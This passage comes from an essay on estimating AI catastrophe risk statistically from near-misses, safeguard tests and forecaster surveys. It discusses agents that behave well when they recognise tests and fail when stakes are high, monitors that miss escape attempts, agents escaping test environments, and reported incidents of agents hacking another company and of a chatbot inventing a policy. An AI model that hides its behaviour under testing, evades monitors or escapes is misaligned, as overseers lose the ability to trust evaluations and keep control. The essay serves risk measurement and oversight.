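The first analyst's estimate hardly changes, because the higher near-miss rate and the lower escalation probability almost cancel out. The second analyst's rises by a third. Both estimates are at least three times what they would have been after two quiet years, so the near-misses are still evidence of higher risk. But the two estimates, which were initially 100-fold apart, still differ by a factor of 77.

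Only evidence about escalation can bring them together, and each harmless near-miss provides very little. It has a probability of 0.999 if the escalation probability is 0.1 percent and 0.9 if it is 10 percent, so it favours the lower figure by 1.11 to one. Three of them favour it by 1.37 to one. The number needed to favour it by 100 to one is

ln 100 / ln(0.999/0.9) = 44

Collecting 44 near-misses at a rate of three every two years would take 29 years. They would also have to be comparable, since trivial escapes are weak evidence about serious ones. Separating 0.1 percent from 1 percent would take about 509 near-misses. A single catastrophe, however, would favour 10 percent over 0.1 percent by 100 to one and cancel out the evidence from the 44 near-misses.

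The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects the use of such figures in government. The example supports that view on the level of risk, because both analysts reasoned correctly and a regulator would have no way to choose between 0.103 and 0.0013. But the analysts agree that near-misses have become more frequent than either expected, and a regulator could act on that without settling the escalation probability.

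### How much would a warning change people's minds?

The invented disagreement is about as large as a real one. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked eight superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction, and a small group of AI experts to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters averaged 0.25 percent and the experts 16.8 percent, a 67-fold gap. Both groups then said how various events would change their estimates.

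| Event | Superforecasters' probability of the event | Superforecasters' estimate multiplies by | Experts' estimate multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, voting or moving freely | 16% | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| By 2030, developers or experts conclude after a costly incident that a top lab's AI was deceptive | 32% | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 38% | 2.4 | 1.4 |

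The 13.4 comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, who would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 10 percent. On average, the other seven would not change theirs. Only about five experts answered each question. Of seven superforecasters who answered again months later, two had raised their estimate of extinction about fourfold, more than the group thought a power-seeking AI would justify. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or the exercise itself may have changed their minds.

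The more a forecaster expects a warning event, the less that event can raise their estimate of catastrophe. An event they consider 38 percent likely can raise it by a factor of 2.6 at most (1/0.38), because their current estimate is an average of the estimates they would hold if the event did or did not happen, weighted by the probability of each. For the same reason, if the event would raise the estimate, its absence must lower it. The experts would multiply their estimate by 0.6 if no power-seeking incident occurred by 2050.

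The July 2026 intrusion resembles the third event because OpenAI's agents hacked another company and staff stopped the tests, though stopping test runs may not count as shutting down an AI. The questions begin to resolve in 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking then whether forecasters change their estimates by as much as they said they would.

### When the systems keep changing

Data on AI models can go out of date faster than data on valves, because a two-year-old model may no longer be in use. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally wanted a risk model to be updated after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI or a new kind of attack, and not only on a fixed schedule.

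Discounting old data, as plants do for ageing equipment, keeps the near-miss rate current but makes it almost impossible to learn about escalation. If near-misses lose half their weight every year and 1.5 happen each year, their total weight can never exceed three, so the evidence would stay at 1.37 to one. Maintaining a weight of 44 would take 22 serious near-misses a year.

The alternative is to model the trend, which can work for common events. Abraham and colleagues found a single lasting shift in deepfake incidents, in March 2022, after which risk stayed above its earlier level for the next 43 months. A trend in escalation is much harder to detect. If the escalation probability started at 0.1 percent and doubled every year, it would be 3.2 percent by the start of the sixth year. With 1.5 near-misses a year, the world would still have had a 95 percent chance of reaching that point without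 a catastrophe. If the probability had stayed at 0.1 percent, the chance would have been 99 percent, so five years without a catastrophe would hardly distinguish the two cases.

Ordinary losses show some sign of a trend like this. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that incidents per unit of AI use are falling while the largest losses are growing. Its examples range from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to a solar company that sued Google in 2025, blaming false claims in AI search results for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. A few lawsuits can't establish a trend, but if this one is real, an analyst who saw only the falling incident rate could wrongly conclude that severe harm was becoming less likely.

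Different AI systems in use at the same time aren't exchangeable either. Suppose chatbots have had 40 harmless near-misses and long-running agents have had four. With a Beta(1, 9) prior, pooling them gives an escalation probability of 1/54, or 1.9 percent. The agents' record alone gives 1/14, or 7.1 percent. An analyst can group systems by what they can do and where companies deploy them, then link the groups with a hierarchical model. But each group will have fewer events, and the analyst will have to judge how similar the groups are before there is enough data to estimate this.

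*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) suggests using the record of a similar group when a group has none of its own. An analyst of warehouse robots might start from the failures of older, non-AI robots, add a small probability of an extreme AI failure, and revise that probability as data arrive. This seems sensible for breakdowns that resemble the old ones, but an estimate of catastrophe depends on the added probability, which is still a guess.

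### Agents that behave well when little is at stake

Unlike a valve, a capable AI agent might recognize when it is being tested, and it might behave well until it had a real chance to gain something by behaving badly. Small failures would then be a poor basis for estimating the probability of large ones.

Suppose an agent could be one of three kinds. A sound agent almost never fails. A careless one fails 1 percent of the time whatever the stakes. A strategic one almost never fails in low-stakes tests but fails 10 percent of the time when the stakes are high. Now suppose the agent, whose kind is unknown, passes 500 low-stakes tests without a failure.

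| Kind of agent | Probability before the tests | Probability after 500 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60% | 85.5% |
| Careless | 30% | 0.3% |
| Strategic | 10% | 14.2% |

The clean record almost rules out a careless agent, but a strategic agent is as likely as a sound one to produce such a record. As a result, the estimated chance of failure when the stakes are high rises slightly, from 1.3 to 1.4 percent. An analyst who left strategic agents out of the model would conclude that the agent was almost certainly safe.

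Better tests would help. If an agent can't tell a staged high-stakes situation from a real one, its behaviour in the staged one is evidence about all three kinds. Not all capable agents wait for the perfect moment, either. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, where staff could catch them, so at least some dangerous behaviour leaves precursors. But the better an agent is at spotting tests, the weaker the evidence from a clean record. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* already finds that differences in how well models evade monitors affect how capability turns into loss of control.

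Even when nobody is hiding anything, small events can be a poor guide to large ones. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) fitted power laws to moderate cyber losses and extended them to losses up to 1,000 times the size of the largest in the data, the MOVEit breach. The forecasts seemed too low compared with a separate list of cyber catastrophes. Such forecasts are sensitive to the fitted exponent, which sets how quickly the chance of exceeding a loss falls as the loss grows. A loss 100 times as large is about 25 times less likely to be exceeded if the exponent is 0.7, and about 400 times less likely if it is 1.3.

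### Catastrophes without a precursor

Some paths to catastrophe may not produce near-misses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes one in which people permanently lose meaningful control of their future through gradual changes to institutions, with no single disaster. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those nobody has yet imagined. An estimate from past events covers only the first kind.

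The analyst can add a separate term for catastrophes that happen without warning. Suppose the second analyst gives this term a Gamma(1, 200) prior, which has a mean of one catastrophe in 200 years. After two years without a catastrophe, the total estimate is 0.0063 a year, and almost four-fifths of it comes from the new term. Near-misses cannot change that term, and another two years without a catastrophe would lower it by only 1 percent.

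As a remedy, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost, much as American insurers must already price hypothetical terrorist attacks. In their mathematical model, repeating this process gives better estimates than using past events alone, under assumptions about what the work costs. The process should find some missing paths, but the underwriters' probabilities would still be judgements, and could be wrong in the same direction if everyone shared a blind spot.

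If a catastrophe would leave nobody to count near-misses, anyone counting them must have survived, however dangerous the near-misses were. An analyst who therefore does not treat survival as evidence has little reason to lower the escalation probability. Without that evidence, the first analyst's estimate after 44 near-misses in 29 years would be 0.15 catastrophes a year instead of 0.028.

Philosophers disagree about whether survivors should reason this way, but the problem arises only for events that would leave almost no observers. California's SB 53 concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Jackson and colleagues. Many people would survive to record such an event, so its absence is ordinary evidence. An analyst can first estimate the probability of a catastrophe on that scale, then consider separately the chance that it leads to extinction. *How Could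 AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same separation.

### Narrower targets

Most of these objections are weaker for failures that happen often enough to count, such as a single safeguard failing on demand. AI companies can measure these failure rates faster than process plants can, because they can run thousands of copies of a test in a day. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 demands requires about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure, which would take 250 years for a valve tested monthly.

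*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) already uses the beta update with a uniform prior for parts that must work on demand. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies a related update to AI agents, separately for each type of task, and repeats it with many priors to see how much the result depends on them. Separating the tasks matters because the overall failure rate depends on how people use the agent. With a uniform prior, an agent that fails two of 200 routine tasks and ten of 50 difficult ones has estimated failure rates of 1.5 and 21 percent. Its estimated overall failure rate is 3.5 percent if a tenth of its tasks are difficult and 11 percent if half are.

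A valve's records tend to leave out its successes, whereas the records of software that monitors agents for escape attempts may leave out its failures, because a missed attempt may leave no trace. Staff can solve this by planting attempts and counting how many the monitor misses. If it misses four of 200 and the prior was Beta(1, 9), its estimated failure probability is 5/210, or 2.4 percent. This figure will be too low unless the agents that make the planted attempts are as inventive as agents that make real ones.

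A company with several safeguards also needs to know how often they fail together. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a caregiving robot with three checks that share one language model and fail 5, 10 and 8 percent of the time. If the checks were independent, all three would fail together in 0.04 percent of cases, but the example assumes 0.4 percent. To estimate the real figure, a company needs logs of how every check performed on the same event, including later checks when an earlier one had already caught the problem.

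Incident counts can also help show whether a new safeguard works. *Belief at Risk* (2026) gives the example of a human approval step that reduces unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, and calls the step 80 percent effective. That figure assumes use stayed the same. If use doubled, the rate per action fell by 90 percent, and if use halved, it fell by only 60 percent.

Exposure is harder to define for agents that work in many steps. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* points out that benchmarks report how many runs lose control within a fixed number of steps, which isn't the risk per attempt. Suppose two agents each have a 0.1 percent chance of escaping at every step, but the second also has a 1 percent chance of stopping safely at each step. By step 100, 9.5 percent of the first agent's runs and 6.1 percent of the second's have escaped. By step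 1,000, the figures are 63 percent and 9.1 percent. A log of when and how each run ended would let an analyst estimate both chances.

Some failures are unlikely to appear in tests but likely to occur once millions of people use a model. If one query in 100,000 is dangerous, 10,000 test queries have only a 9.5 percent chance of including one, while a million real queries almost certainly will. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful response, measures how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, and extrapolates to the scale of real use. It reports that its forecasts are frequently accurate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) likewise uses estimates from one set of queries to model the risk on held-out queries. Both methods assume that later queries resemble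 the test queries, which will be less true if attackers search for weaknesses.

| Quantity to update | Records needed |
|---|---|
| A monitor's failure rate per escape attempt | Planted attempts, and how many the monitor missed |
| Joint failure of several safeguards | The result of every safeguard on each event |
| An agent's failure rate on a type of task | Attempts and failures for each type, and the mix of tasks in real use |
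| Escape attempts per step or hour | The length of every run and how it ended |
| Effect of a new safeguard | Incidents and amount of use, before and after |
| Rare harmful responses | Estimated probabilities for a large sample of realistic queries |

A company could use such records to fill in an event tree for one scenario, such as an agent escaping its test environment, and update each branch's probability separately for every new model. It could also forecast the number of escape attempts in the next month and then count them, which would show within months whether the estimates were accurate.
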